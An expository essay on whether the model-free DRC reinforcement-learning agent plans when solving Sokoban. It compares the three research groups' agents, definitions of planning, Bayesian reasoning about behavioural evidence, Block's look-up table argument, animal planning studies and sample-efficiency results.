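# Behavioural criteria for calling a model-free reinforcement-learning agent a planner

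## The agents and the puzzle they were tested on

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. A model-free agent learns from reward alone and has no separate component for predicting what its actions will do. Planning means choosing an action by forming possible courses of action and judging them by their predicted consequences. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, a paper from the AI company DeepMind, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) described a model-free agent that behaved very much like a planner, which seems surprising given that it had no separate component for prediction. They proposed three signs of a planner: it should learn from little data, generalise fairly easily to different situations, and do better with more time to compute. To test generalisation further, they tried their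 agent on problems harder than the ones it had trained on.

Their main test was Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Two other groups later trained agents of the same design to study their internal workings: Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, and Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*.

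### Reward, policy, value and model

Play proceeds in time steps. At each step *t* the agent receives an observation *x_t*, which in a puzzle is the current board, and outputs a policy, meaning a probability for every action open to it. It draws an action *a_t* from those probabilities, the board changes, and a reward *R_t* arrives, which may be negative. Training aims at the return, the sum of all rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less:

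G_t = R_t + γR_{t+1} + γ²R_{t+2} + …

The discount factor γ is 0.97 in all three groups' agents, so a reward fifty steps away counts for about a fifth as much as an immediate one. The agent also outputs a value *v_t*, its estimate of the return it will collect if it keeps following its current policy.

All three groups used actor-critic training, in which the policy is the actor and the value is the critic. After a stretch of play, the training program works out an estimate *g_t* of the return from the rewards that actually followed, and changes the network's weights θ in the direction

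(g_t − v_t) ∇_θ log π_θ(a_t | x_0, …, x_t).

Here π_θ is the policy, and the gradient ∇_θ points towards weights that would make action *a_t* more probable. If play went better than the value estimate, the bracket is positive and the action becomes more likely next time; if it went worse, the action becomes less likely. A companion update moves the value estimate towards the return. Neither update requires the network to predict the next board. The network does predict the value, but this is a single number that doesn't specify where any box will be.

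A model-based agent has a component that predicts the next state. Bush and colleagues give the example of MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns a model of its environment and then runs Monte Carlo tree search on it. The search builds a tree of possible continuations inside the model, puts most of its effort into the branches that look best so far, and uses the results to choose a move. *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Weber, Racanière and colleagues, 2017) describes a mixed design, in which a learned model plays out one imagined future for each available action and a neural network learns how to interpret the results. According to the paper's introduction, a model should improve generalisation, reduce the need for data, and let the agent play better by using more computation. Two years later, Guez and colleagues, several of whom had worked on that agent, looked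 for roughly the same benefits in an agent with no model.

In background planning, an agent uses a model during training to improve its policy by practising on imagined experience, and it may then act by simply following that policy. In decision-time planning, the agent forms and evaluates courses of action for the current board when it chooses a move, as MuZero does. Bush and colleagues use "planning" to mean only decision-time planning. That usage fits here because the dispute is over what the agent does when it moves, and nobody doubts that a great deal of work went on during training.

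A planner differs from an amortised reactive policy, which is a mapping from situations to actions learned in training that lets the agent act without weighing alternatives. For example, noughts and crosses has only a few thousand positions, so someone could work out the best reply to each, write the replies in a table, and then play perfectly by looking them up. All the looking ahead would happen while making the table. No network could hold a table for every Sokoban board, but one might learn rules of thumb that cover most of them, and its play could then be hard to tell from a planner's.

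### Sokoban

The player stands on a grid with walls, some boxes and an equal number of target squares, and has to get every box onto a target. It moves up, down, left or right, and can push boxes but not pull them. Moving into a box pushes it one square in the same direction, unless a wall or another box is in the way, in which case nothing moves.

The puzzle is hard because the player can't pull boxes, which makes many mistakes permanent. A box in a corner stays there. A box against a straight wall can slide along the wall but can't come away from it, since the player would have to stand inside the wall to push it out. Weber and colleagues chose Sokoban partly because a human player has to think ahead to avoid such mistakes, and they expected an artificial player to benefit from doing the same.

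Even in a small level, a move that looks sensible can make the puzzle unsolvable. Suppose a room three squares by three has a box in the middle and the player just to its left. The only exit is a one-square doorway in the middle of the right-hand wall, and the doorway is itself a target. Behind it is one empty square, from which a passage runs down to a square with the second box on it, then the second target, then a dead end. Two pushes would put the first box on the doorway target, but the player could then no longer reach the second box. A third push would move the first box onto the empty square, against the far wall, where it would still block the passage. Even the first push makes the level unsolvable, because it leaves the box in front of the doorway, where the player can only push it through or into a corner of the room.

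The solution takes sixteen moves. The player walks round the near box, goes through the doorway, pushes the far box down onto its target, comes back the same way, and only then pushes the near box into the doorway. A player that always deals with the nearest box first will never find this solution.

Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, a 1997 result by Joseph Culberson that Bush and colleagues cite. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, however long it takes. "Complete" means that every problem in the class translates efficiently into Sokoban, so a fast general method for Sokoban would be a fast method for all of them, and few people expect one to exist. The theorem covers boards of any size, but the levels in these experiments are ten squares by ten, with walls all round the edge and four boxes.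 Taufeeque and colleagues give a median solution length of thirty moves for the ordinary training levels. They also solved levels with A*, a classical search algorithm that finds shortest solutions, which took between a few seconds and fifteen minutes per level on one processor. A conventional search program can therefore solve these puzzles with some effort, and the theorem doesn't imply that every one of them is very hard.

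Rewards follow a scheme from the 2017 paper. The agent gets +1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, +10 for finishing the level, and a small penalty at every step. An episode ends when the agent finishes the level or after about 120 steps. Weber and colleagues added the intermediate rewards because random moves almost never solve a level, so an agent rewarded only at the finish would have almost nothing to learn from. The −1 stops the agent from collecting reward for ever by pushing one box on and off a target. However, the intermediate rewards could lead a short-sighted policy to favour the wrong moves. In the little level above, the fatal line of play earns +1 on the second move, while the correct one earns nothing until the seventh, even though solving the level earns far more in total.

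### The DRC

The main agent is the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). A DRC(D,N) has D layers and runs them N times for each action. All three groups studied DRC(3,3) most closely.

An encoder made of convolutional layers first processes each new board. A convolutional layer applies one small filter at every position of a grid, so it computes the same function of each neighbourhood. In the agent of Guez and colleagues, the encoder turns the picture of the board into *i_t*, a ten-by-ten grid with 32 numbers at each position. This grid keeps the layout of the board, with one position for each square of the puzzle.

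The encoded board then goes to the ConvLSTM layers. An LSTM (long short-term memory) is a recurrent unit, meaning that it keeps some internal numbers from one round of computation to the next. It holds a cell state, which is its memory, and produces an output. Three gates, each a value between 0 and 1, regulate the flow:

new cell state = forget gate × old cell state + input gate × new content

output = output gate × tanh(new cell state)

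A ConvLSTM stores its memory in a grid like the board, whereas an ordinary LSTM stores it as one long list of numbers. Each square has its own 32 numbers in each layer. The network computes the gates and the new content using convolutions with three-by-three filters, so it updates each square's memory from what that square and its eight neighbours hold.

The D layers run in order from bottom to top, and one run through all of them is a tick. Each layer takes in the encoded board, its own output and cell state from the previous tick, and the current output of the layer below. The bottom layer instead receives the top layer's output from the previous tick, so information travels down the stack as well as up.

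Write *s* for everything the layers hold, all the cell states and outputs together, and *f* for one tick. The network's state after it has dealt with the board at time *t* is then

s_t = f(f(… f(s_{t−1}, i_t) …, i_t), i_t),

with *f* applied N times. For DRC(3,3) this comes to s_t = f(f(f(s_{t−1}, i_t), i_t), i_t), or nine layers of computation one after another before each move. The three layers have different weights, but every tick uses the same weights as the tick before. The encoded board enters afresh each time, so the network need not spend memory on where the walls are. And the innermost term is *s_{t−1}*, the state left over from the previous action. The network doesn't start again from nothing at each move: whatever it computed about the level before the first move is still there for the second. This is also what makes it possible to hold the board still at the start of a level,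 let the network run for a few extra steps, and see whether its play improves.

With three-by-three filters, information moves only one square per layer. In nine layers it can cross nine squares, enough to span the board in a straight line but perhaps not enough to follow a winding route round the walls. In DRC(1,1) it moves one square per action. Guez and colleagues addressed this with an operation called pool-and-inject. For each of the 32 channels of a layer's output, the network takes the average and the maximum over the whole board, passes these through a learned linear map, and copies the result to every square as extra input on the next tick. This gives every square a crude summary of the whole board. Weber and colleagues had introduced a similar operation inside the explicit environment model of one of their agents. Without pool-and-inject, the DRC learned more slowly at first but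 ended up equally good.

After the last tick, an output head combines the top layer's output with the encoded board, flattens the grid into a list of numbers and feeds it through a layer of 256 hidden units. The head then computes the action probabilities and the value, both of which are required for actor-critic training.

Guez and colleagues stress that the DRC has no parts laid out like a search tree or a forward simulation, unlike earlier networks whose structure imitated particular planning algorithms. That is broadly fair, though they concede some "weak but common inductive biases", or built-in leanings towards certain solutions. These leanings suit Sokoban rather well. A push affects only neighbouring squares and follows the same rule everywhere, and the DRC has a memory for each square and applies the same local update everywhere. The design doesn't require the network to plan, but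 it would suit a network learning to work out box movements square by square.

### The feed-forward comparison

If the DRC's play depends partly on repeated computation and memory, a network without either should play differently. The ResNet, or residual network, provides this comparison. It is a deep feed-forward network in which each block's input skips past the block and is added to its output, which makes very deep networks trainable. The Sokoban version has nine sections of three convolutional layers each, 27 layers in all. It takes a board as input, outputs a policy and a value, and retains no information for the next move.

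The ResNet is a strong baseline. Guez and colleagues acknowledge that, with 27 layers, it could in principle carry out a step-by-step procedure within a single pass. But it can't store intermediate results from one move to the next, so it computes the same thing each time it sees the same board. Its failure to gain from extra steps on an unchanged board therefore follows from its architecture and isn't evidence about what it learned.

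The DRC has no size advantage either, although the published figures are confusing. The 2019 paper gives about 2.0 million parameters (adjustable weights) for DRC(3,3) and 52.6 million for the Sokoban ResNet. Taufeeque and colleagues rebuilt both and counted 1.29 million and 3.07 million, which makes the ResNet a little over twice as large. The original team confirmed to them that the rebuilt architecture was comparable in size and that some of the printed numbers were typos. The two networks also differ in ways other than recurrence, such as filter size, so a performance gap between them can't be attributed to memory alone. Guez and colleagues also ran several narrower tests that compared DRCs with different values of D and N.

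### How the level sets came about

The levels come from Boxoban, a public collection that Guez, Mirza and colleagues released in three grades of difficulty (*boxoban levels*, 2018). Each grade after the first consists of levels that a trained network failed to solve.

Unfiltered levels come directly from Weber and colleagues' random level generator, with 900,000 for training, 100,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing. Some are difficult, because difficult levels were not removed.

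For the medium levels, Guez and colleagues trained a DRC(1,1) and wiped its memory at every time step. The network solved about 95% of unfiltered levels. They then generated new levels and kept only those it failed to solve in ten attempts, which differ because the agent samples its actions from the policy. This gave them 450,000 levels for training and 50,000 for validation. If the network failed on only about 5% of new levels, they must have generated at least ten million or so to find 500,000 that it failed to solve all ten times.

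To select the hard levels, the team trained a stronger filter, a DRC(3,3) with its memory intact this time, on a mixture of unfiltered and medium levels until it solved about 85%. From a separate batch of medium levels, they took the first 3,332 that this agent could not solve in ten attempts.

So "medium" and "hard" are defined by which levels two particular networks failed to solve. The network used to filter the medium set has one layer, one tick and no memory. It is about as close to an amortised reactive policy as this family of networks gets, so a level it fails ten times is a reasonable place to look for something more than stored responses. But the filtering doesn't record why the network failed. The solution may have been long, the level may have contained a trap like the doorway above, or the layout may have been unlike anything common in training. Only the trap obviously requires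 foresight. The network used to filter the hard set has the same design as the agents under test, so a DRC's score on that set measures how well it does on levels that an earlier, less thoroughly trained DRC failed to solve.

### Three groups, three agents

Results from the three groups appear side by side in discussions of whether the DRC plans, although they come from different agents.

| Agent | Input | Training steps | Penalty per step |
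|---|---|---|---|
| Guez and colleagues | 80×80 colour image, each square a small picture of 8×8 pixels | 1 to 2 billion | 0.01 as printed |
| Taufeeque and colleagues | 10×10 colour image, one pixel per square | 2.003 billion | 0.1 |
| Bush and colleagues | 8×8 grid of symbols, seven possible contents per square, outer wall left off | 250 million | 0.01 |

The differences in input matter least, because all three inputs show the whole board. The agent of Guez and colleagues just has to learn what a box looks like as well. Training time matters more. Bush and colleagues trained their agent for an eighth as many steps as Taufeeque and colleagues did, so it is less fully trained, and a difference between the two groups' findings could come from that.

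The papers use different penalties for each step. Guez and colleagues write that they follow the reward structure of the 2017 paper, but they give the penalty as 0.01, where the 2017 paper has 0.1. Either they changed it without saying so or the figure is a misprint, which is plausible because their parameter counts also contain errors. Taufeeque and colleagues used 0.1, and Bush and colleagues used 0.01. The choice affects how much the agent gains by finishing quickly. At 0.1 a step, an agent that uses all 120 steps loses 12 points before discounting, which is more than the bonus for finishing the level. At 0.01, it loses 1.2. Six wasted moves lose the agent 0.6 points under the higher penalty and 0.06 under the lower one, so they need a better explanation when the penalty is higher.

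Taufeeque and colleagues matched the published learning curves for DRC(3,3) and the ResNet, but not for DRC(1,1), the smallest network. Their DRC(1,1) trained less stably, and its success rate fluctuated. Comparisons that rely on it are therefore less reliable.

The agents also differ in the actions available to them. Guez and colleagues count five actions in Sokoban, and Bush and colleagues list the fifth as staying put. The main agent of Taufeeque and colleagues has only the four moves, so on its own it can let time pass only by moving around or bumping into obstacles.

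## What behaviour can and cannot show about planning

Whether an agent plans depends partly on the definition of planning, and researchers use several. Some definitions concern what happens inside the agent, which behavioural tests can't measure directly.

### Definitions in use

The usual starting point is the definition in Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook of reinforcement learning. In the chapter *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods*, they use "planning" for any computation that takes a model of the environment and produces or improves a policy. The agent can use a model to simulate experience because, given a state and an action, the model produces a possible next state, or all the possible ones with their probabilities. This definition includes background planning but excludes planning without a model, so an agent with nothing that counts as a model doesn't qualify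 as a planner, however well it plays.

Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2020), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, describe a model as reversible access to the environment. An agent with a model can try an action, return to the same state and try another, whereas an agent acting in the world has to continue from wherever its last action left it. The difference is large in Sokoban, where a player can't pull a box back out of a corner but can imagine pushing it there repeatedly. Moerland and colleagues also require a planner to store a local solution, which covers only some states, such as those near the current one, and can then be discarded. A learned policy is a global solution because it covers every state.

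Guez and colleagues objected that definitions based on explicit look-ahead emphasise the mechanism of planning rather than its effect, foresight. They imagined a deep network that has learned from examples to imitate a planner with "near-perfect fidelity", and asked whether a definition should deny that such a network is effectively planning. They preferred a definition that does not depend on an agent's inner workings. In their behaviourist approach, planning is a property of how the agent interacts with its environment, and they measure it by the three signs.

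Bush and colleagues dropped the requirement for an explicit model but still defined planning by what happens inside the agent. The agent must form plans (sequences of possible future actions), evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by them when it acts. How it makes the predictions doesn't matter. In an appendix, they argue that researchers in other fields mean much the same thing by planning. Classical AI treats it as searching for a sequence of actions that leads from the current state to a goal, and the neuroscientists Marcelo Mattar and Máté Lengyel define it as selecting actions by the desirability of their outcomes.

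An actor-critic agent's value estimate is a prediction about the future, but it doesn't meet the evaluation condition because it covers only the agent's current policy. To evaluate a plan, an agent has to predict the consequences of that particular plan, for example that a certain push will block a doorway.

Taufeeque and colleagues distinguish plans from search. A plan is a sequence of actions the agent intends to take. A search algorithm considers many plans, evaluates them by their predicted outcomes and picks the best. A driver following memorised directions has a plan but hasn't searched for one.

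A hypothetical agent shows how much depends on the choice of definition. Suppose an agent trained by reward alone meets the small level described earlier, where the near box must stay out of the doorway until the player has dealt with the far box. Before moving, the agent marks a route for the near box into the doorway. It then works out that a box there would cut the player off from the far box, so it erases the route, marks one for the far box, puts the near box's route after it, and carries out the revised plan. This agent, which I will call the repairer, only ever has one plan at a time and repairs that plan when it finds a fault.

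Suppose someone trains a feed-forward network, the copy, on millions of the repairer's moves until it picks the same move as the repairer on almost every board, including new ones. The copy does this without marking any routes.

| Definition | The repairer | The copy |
|---|---|---|
| Sutton and Barto: uses a model to produce or improve a policy | No, unless its rules for marking routes amount to a model | No |
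| Guez and colleagues: behaves as a planner should | Yes, if it passes the tests | Unclear |
| Bush and colleagues: forms plans, evaluates them and is guided by them | Yes | No |
| Taufeeque and colleagues: has a plan | Yes | No |
| Taufeeque and colleagues: searches | No, because it never chooses among several plans | No |

The copy is awkward for the behaviourist definition. It is the kind of imitator that Guez and colleagues thought might deserve to be called a planner. It copes with new boards, but it needed millions of examples, and it can't benefit from extra time because it has no memory. It would therefore fail two of their three tests, although its moves are nearly identical to the repairer's.

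The repairer plans in the sense used here, which follows Bush and colleagues, because it judges courses of action one after another by their predicted consequences, but it doesn't search. The same issue arises with real agents. Taufeeque and colleagues called their evidence for plans inside the DRC conclusive and their evidence for search very slight.

### Necessary conditions, sufficient conditions and evidence

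A strict behaviourist counts any agent that shows the behavioural signs of planning as a planner and has nothing further to find out. Anyone who defines planning by what happens inside the agent has to infer it from those signs, and that inference depends on how the signs are connected to the internal process.

A sign is necessary for planning if every planner shows it, and sufficient if only planners show it. Guez and colleagues introduced their three signs as properties that an agent equipped with planning "should exhibit", which sounds like a necessary condition. Necessary conditions can only rule agents out, so an agent that shows all three signs may still not be a planner.

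The signs aren't strictly necessary either. A planner that finds a complete solution before its first move gains nothing from more time, and one that misjudges what its actions do may plan and still fail. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports the second problem in Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. The study used internal criteria, counting the model as planning if it encoded a word or symbol that it would write later and this encoding influenced what it wrote before then. Gemma met both criteria in some cases where it was planning towards a wrong answer. It also planned on some tasks and improvised on others, with no clear pattern. An agent might likewise plan on some Sokoban levels and rely on habit on others, and its average score wouldn't reveal this.

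If the signs are neither necessary nor sufficient, they can still be evidence. Bayes' rule gives their strength:

P(planner | pass) / P(non-planner | pass) = P(planner) / P(non-planner) × P(pass | planner) / P(pass | non-planner)

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. A high pass rate among planners isn't enough to make it large, because non-planners may pass nearly as often.

In an invented example, 20 of 100 agents plan. On some test, 19 of the 20 planners pass, and so do 64 of the 80 non-planners. Of the 83 agents that pass, 19 are planners, so a pass raises the probability that an agent plans from 20% to only 23%. If eight non-planners had passed instead of 64, with the planners' results unchanged, a pass would have raised it to 70%. In the first case, a failure is more informative than a pass. Only one of the 17 agents that fail is a planner, so a failure lowers the probability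 from 20% to 6%.

Passing three tests is much stronger evidence of planning than passing one if the tests are independent. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that all twenty planners and a quarter of the eighty non-planners pass each test. After one test, twenty planners and twenty non-planners remain, so an agent that passed has a 50% probability of being a planner. If the tests are independent for non-planners, about five of those twenty also pass the second test and about one passes all three, which raises the probability to about 94%. But if the same twenty non-planners pass every test because they share some useful feature, the second and third tests eliminate none of them, and the probability stays at 50%.

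The DRC's square-by-square design suits Sokoban whether or not the network plans. It could help the network learn from few levels, cope with new ones, and improve its answer over several rounds of computation. These three signs of planning are therefore unlikely to be independent, and multiplying their likelihood ratios would overstate the evidence.

The pass rate of non-planners is the hardest number to estimate because it depends on which non-planners one considers. The ResNet's performance, for instance, is a poor guide to how an agent with memory but no plans would perform when given extra time. A fair test needs to compare the agent with the most capable non-planner anyone can think of.

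### Block's look-up table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block challenged the view that intelligence is the capacity to give sensible replies to whatever a questioner types. He imagined a machine that matches intelligent behaviour perfectly by looking up its replies. Programmers first list every conversation that people could type in an hour and in which one side's replies are all sensible. When the questioner types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next sentence. When the questioner answers, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on.

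This machine would converse sensibly for an hour, but Block writes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that all the intelligence in its conversation is the programmers'. He compares it to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters by relaying each one's moves to the other. The man's brilliant play is not evidence that he is brilliant himself. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

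The argument also shows that no pattern of play is logically sufficient for planning. A table that listed a good move for every Sokoban board would play perfectly without looking ahead. A table could also imitate an agent that benefits from extra time if its moves depended on all the boards shown so far, as the replies of Block's machine depend on the whole conversation. It could list a poor move for when a level first appears and a good one for when the same board has been shown six times.

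Block considered the objection that such a table would be impossibly large. Starting from the psychologist George Miller's estimate of 10^30 grammatical twenty-word sentences, he estimated roughly 10^1500 strings for an hour's conversation, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He answered that his machine need only be logically possible, because behaviourists were making a claim about the concept of intelligence, and a single conceivable exception refutes such a claim.

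That answer works against a definition, but it is much less useful for finding out what an actual network does. In Sokoban, simple arithmetic rules out the table. There are about 6 × 10^29 ways to fill the eight-by-eight area inside the outer wall with four boxes, four empty targets, a player, and either floor or wall in every other square. Most of these boards may be unsolvable, but even if only one in a billion were a proper puzzle, more than 10^20 would remain. A DRC(3,3), with little more than a million parameters, can't contain the table. Guez and colleagues relied on the same reasoning when they chose puzzles with too many layouts for an agent to memorise what to do in each.

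Block considered a similar proposal, which defines intelligence as giving sensible replies without needing resources that grow exponentially. He pointed out a problem for a strict behaviourist: this definition includes a condition on internal processing, which is what Block was arguing for. The number of parameters in a network is likewise a fact about its insides. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, defends behaviourism without this concession. It argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not because of the nature of its processes. To make the same defence for planning, someone would have to find a difference in play between the table and a planner.

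A table of every answer would be too large to store, but a machine could still rely on stored rules. Block himself suggested that a machine built only to converse as well as most people might combine a fairly small set of stored conversations with a "bag of tricks". He had in mind Joseph Weizenbaum's program of about two hundred lines, which imitated a psychiatrist by reacting to key words such as "father".

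Sokoban has rules of this kind. "Never push a box into a corner that isn't a target" requires checking only one square and its neighbours, and it applies to every one of those 10^29 boards. "Never push a box against a long wall that has no target along it" is only slightly more complicated. To apply it, a DRC would have to pass information along the wall from square to square, which could take several ticks. This makes it a multi-step heuristic, one that takes several rounds of computation but never compares candidate plans. A network with a million parameters could store a great many such rules, and they would work on levels it had never seen. They are the serious alternative explanation to planning, and Bush and colleagues acknowledge this when they ask whether the DRC's planning-like behaviour might be merely "a result of complex learned heuristics".

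### The two-step task

Neuroscientists have faced the same difficulty in much smaller tasks. Their traditional test for planning in animals is outcome devaluation. An experimenter trains an animal to press one lever for one flavour of food pellet and another lever for a second flavour, then spoils one flavour by pairing it with illness. The animal then gets access to both levers, but neither delivers any food. If it foresees which pellet each lever brings, it will avoid the lever for the spoiled flavour. A simple model-free learner has only a stored value for each lever, and spoiling the flavour away from the levers doesn't change those values, so it should press both as before.

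The two-step task was meant to make the same distinction over long runs of choices. A player chooses action A or action B. A usually leads to state *a* and B to state *b*, but on 30% of trials the destinations are swapped. In either state the player makes a second choice, which is rewarded with a probability that drifts over time. The rare transitions help distinguish model-free from model-based learners. Suppose the player chooses A, lands in *b* and gets a reward. A simple model-free learner tends to choose A again. A model-based learner raises its estimate of *b*'s value and switches to B, the usual way to get there. Researchers therefore took it as the mark of planning if a reward made the player more likely to repeat its first choice after a common transition and less likely after a rare one.

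Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, simulated several kinds of learner on the two-step task. Planning brought almost no advantage in the original version, where the best model-based agent won on 55.7% of trials and a simple model-free agent on 55.8%. They then tried a reduced version suited to animals, with common transitions on 80% of trials and no second choice. One of the two states gave a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these probabilities swapped between blocks of trials. In this version, the model-based agent won on 64.9% of trials and the simple model-free agent on 59.4%.

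In the reduced task, however, the simple model-free agent now showed the pattern that was supposed to indicate planning, although its learning was designed to ignore which transition had occurred. This happened because an agent that already strongly prefers the better action tends to choose it, reach the good state by a common transition and collect a reward. It then repeats the choice, largely because of that initial preference. Akam and colleagues confirmed that the analysis could correct for this by taking into account whether each choice had been the better one.

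The correction didn't work against a cleverer model-free agent that used the last trial's result as a cue. For each of the four possible results (reward or no reward, in *a* or in *b*), it learned by trial and error how good A and B were. This gave it rules such as "after a reward in *b*, choose B", which worked because the good state stayed good for a while. The agent never predicted where an action would lead. In effect it had a look-up table with eight entries, so the argument from size doesn't apply. Another agent kept a running estimate of which state was currently good and made a fixed choice for each state. Both agents behaved much like planners and won more often than the ordinary model-free agents, so learning from reward would tend to favour their strategies.

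The result matters for recurrent networks. In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (2018), Jane Wang and colleagues trained an LSTM on a two-step task with model-free reinforcement learning. With its weights fixed, the network made choices that showed the model-based pattern. Guez and colleagues cite this work as support for the idea that general recurrent networks can learn model-based behaviour. That is a fair description of the behaviour, but the choices alone don't establish that the network was looking ahead. An LSTM has the memory to keep a running estimate of which state is good, and an agent that does this and makes a fixed choice for each estimate produces a very similar pattern.

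A better design can exclude some of these rival explanations. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a two-step task in which the common and rare transitions occasionally swap. After a swap, a rule such as "after a reward in *b*, choose B" stops working, whereas a model-based agent can update its model and carry on. The change doesn't exclude every habit, because an agent that tracked both the good state and the current transitions could still manage with four stored answers, one for each combination. But this is a more elaborate set of habits than the original task required.

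### Planning in ravens

In 2017 Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath reported that ravens plan flexibly for the future. Their birds learned to get food by dropping a stone into an apparatus or, in another condition, by giving a bottle cap to a person. They also learned that certain other objects were useless. In the tests, a raven chose between the useful object and three useless ones while the apparatus or the person was absent. It could use its choice only after fifteen minutes or, in one experiment, seventeen hours. In some tests the options also included a small piece of food. The ravens usually took the useful object, as if they foresaw needing it.

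Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, simulated this experiment and an earlier one on apes, using a learner that can't imagine the future at all. It stores two kinds of number. One, *v*, is the strength of its tendency to perform a certain behaviour when it perceives a certain object or situation. The other, *w*, is the learned value of the object or situation itself. After each behaviour both numbers change according to what comes next:

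Δv = α(u′ + w′ − v)

Δw = α(u′ + w′ − w)

Here *u′* is the inborn value of whatever comes next, *w′* is its learned value, and the learning rate α is 0.2. The food reward has an inborn value of 6. All behaviours start with *v* at 1, and the learner is more likely to choose a behaviour with a higher *v*.

In a simplified example that leaves out Lind's small costs for each action, a bird learning to use the stone starts with learned values of zero. On the first trial, picking up the stone leads to an apparatus that has no value yet, so the tendency to pick it up falls from 1 to 0.8. Using the stone then brings food, which raises the learned value of the apparatus from 0 to 1.2. On the second trial, picking up the stone leads to something worth 1.2, so the tendency rises to 0.88. It reaches 1.14 on the third trial and approaches 6 with further practice. The value of the food has spread back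 to an earlier action that never brings food directly. The bird will now pick up a stone with no apparatus in sight, and it will prefer the stone to a piece of food worth 2.

Lind's simulation of 500 artificial animals reproduced the main patterns in both studies. The simulated ravens did better than the simulated apes, as the real ones had, probably because the ravens had more prior training, including practice with the useless objects. However, the simulation underestimated the ravens' success with the stone and fitted the last ape experiment poorly. When Lind removed *w*, the learner never came to prefer the useful object and increasingly took the small piece of food. A researcher who had tested only this simpler learner would have concluded that associative learning couldn't explain the ravens' behaviour.

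Osvath and Kabadayi defined flexible planning as making decisions about futures beyond what one can currently perceive, in domains where one has no inborn predisposition. Lind points out that the simulated learner meets this definition, although it can't simulate outcomes mentally. He concludes only that nobody can rule out the associative explanation, which leaves open whether real ravens have foresight. *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, a review of research on bird cognition, treats the raven results as still in dispute. It also cites evidence that birds have abilities beyond association, such as chicks' ability to find their way round a barrier without prior experience.

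Lind recommends testing animals without rewards, so that they can't learn the right answer during the test. The DRC meets this requirement, because its weights no longer change when researchers test it on new levels. But it had far more training beforehand than the ravens, which had 35 practice trials with the bottle cap before their tests. The DRC of Guez and colleagues had at least a billion steps of play, during which the value of finishing a level could spread back to the moves that make it possible.

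## Learning from little data

An agent can learn from little data in two ways. It may play well after few environment steps (moves of actual play), or it may need few distinct training levels, however often it replays them. An agent that plays a billion steps on 1,000 levels has seen few levels but has played each one more than 8,000 times on average, since episodes last at most about 120 steps. An agent trained for 20 million steps on the full set of 900,000 levels has had little practice, though on a wide variety of levels, and has probably played fewer episodes than there are levels.

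Guez and colleagues reported both kinds of result and offered one argument for why they matter. They write that model-based reinforcement learning often starts from the intuition that an agent can learn a model, such as the rules of chess, more efficiently than it can learn to predict the value of every chess position. On this argument, a planner needs to learn only the rules, because it can work out the moves from them, so an agent that learns from little data is probably a planner.

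### Learning curves on Sokoban

Guez and colleagues trained seven kinds of network on unfiltered levels and measured the share of test levels each could solve.

| Network | After 20 million steps | After 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | 80% | 99% |
| CNN, a plain convolutional network without memory | 25% | 92% |
| I2A, the 2017 agent that imagines futures with a learned model | 21% | 84% |
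| ResNet | 14% | 96% |
| VIN, a network with a built-in planning module | 12% | 56% |
| Flat LSTM, with three layers and three ticks but no grid | 5% | 74% |
| ATreeC, a network shaped like a search tree | 1% | 57% |

When Taufeeque and colleagues rebuilt the DRC and the ResNet, they again found that the DRC had a large early lead. Their DRC solved 95.4% of unfiltered test levels after 100 million steps, and the ResNet needed a billion steps to match that. On medium levels, the DRC solved 47.9% and the ResNet 18.6% after 100 million steps. After two billion steps, the DRC was still ahead, with 76.6% to the ResNet's 59.4%.

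The other rows of the table fit the argument less well. I2A has an explicit model and uses it to look ahead, yet it learned no faster than the CNN, which has neither a model nor a memory. I2A may have been at some disadvantage, because Guez and colleagues trained its model alongside the policy, whereas the 2017 team had trained it beforehand. The CNN also led the ResNet early on but finished behind it, so early speed isn't a reliable guide to final skill.

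*Thinker* (Chung, Anokhin and Krueger, 2023) compared the DRC with more methods, including MuZero. After 20 million steps, the published DRC had solved 80% of levels, and none of the other existing methods had passed 21%. Bush and colleagues mention the DRC's lead over MuZero as behaviour that suggests planning. The lead is odd evidence for planning, because MuZero plans by tree search and should also have learned quickly if planning made agents learn Sokoban quickly. Chung and colleagues attribute the DRC's success to a "well-suited prior for the game", meaning that its design suited Sokoban before training began. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that Chung and colleagues' own copy of the DRC learned considerably more slowly than the original, so the speed depends partly on training details unrelated to planning.

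### From rules to moves

In Sokoban, the rules are much simpler than the right moves. The result of a move depends only on what the next square holds and, if that is a box, on what lies behind it. There are five cases, the same in all four directions, and an agent could meet all of them in its first few levels. A list of the right moves would have to cover more than 10^20 boards. This isn't true of every game. In a game with elaborate moving scenery where running to the right always wins, the right move is far easier to learn than the rules.

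Even in Sokoban, simple rules help an agent only if its training teaches them. A model-based agent typically learns them by comparing its prediction with what happened after each move. The DRC learns only from reward, so if it learns how boxes move, it does so because this helps it get more reward.

A planner with unlimited time needs only the rules. The A* program that Taufeeque and colleagues used had no training, only the rules and a crude estimate of the work remaining. The estimate was the sum of each box's distance to its nearest target, counted along rows and columns. But the program could take up to fifteen minutes on a level. A planner limited to the DRC(3,3)'s nine layers of computation per move can't examine many continuations, so it has to learn from experience which ones are promising.

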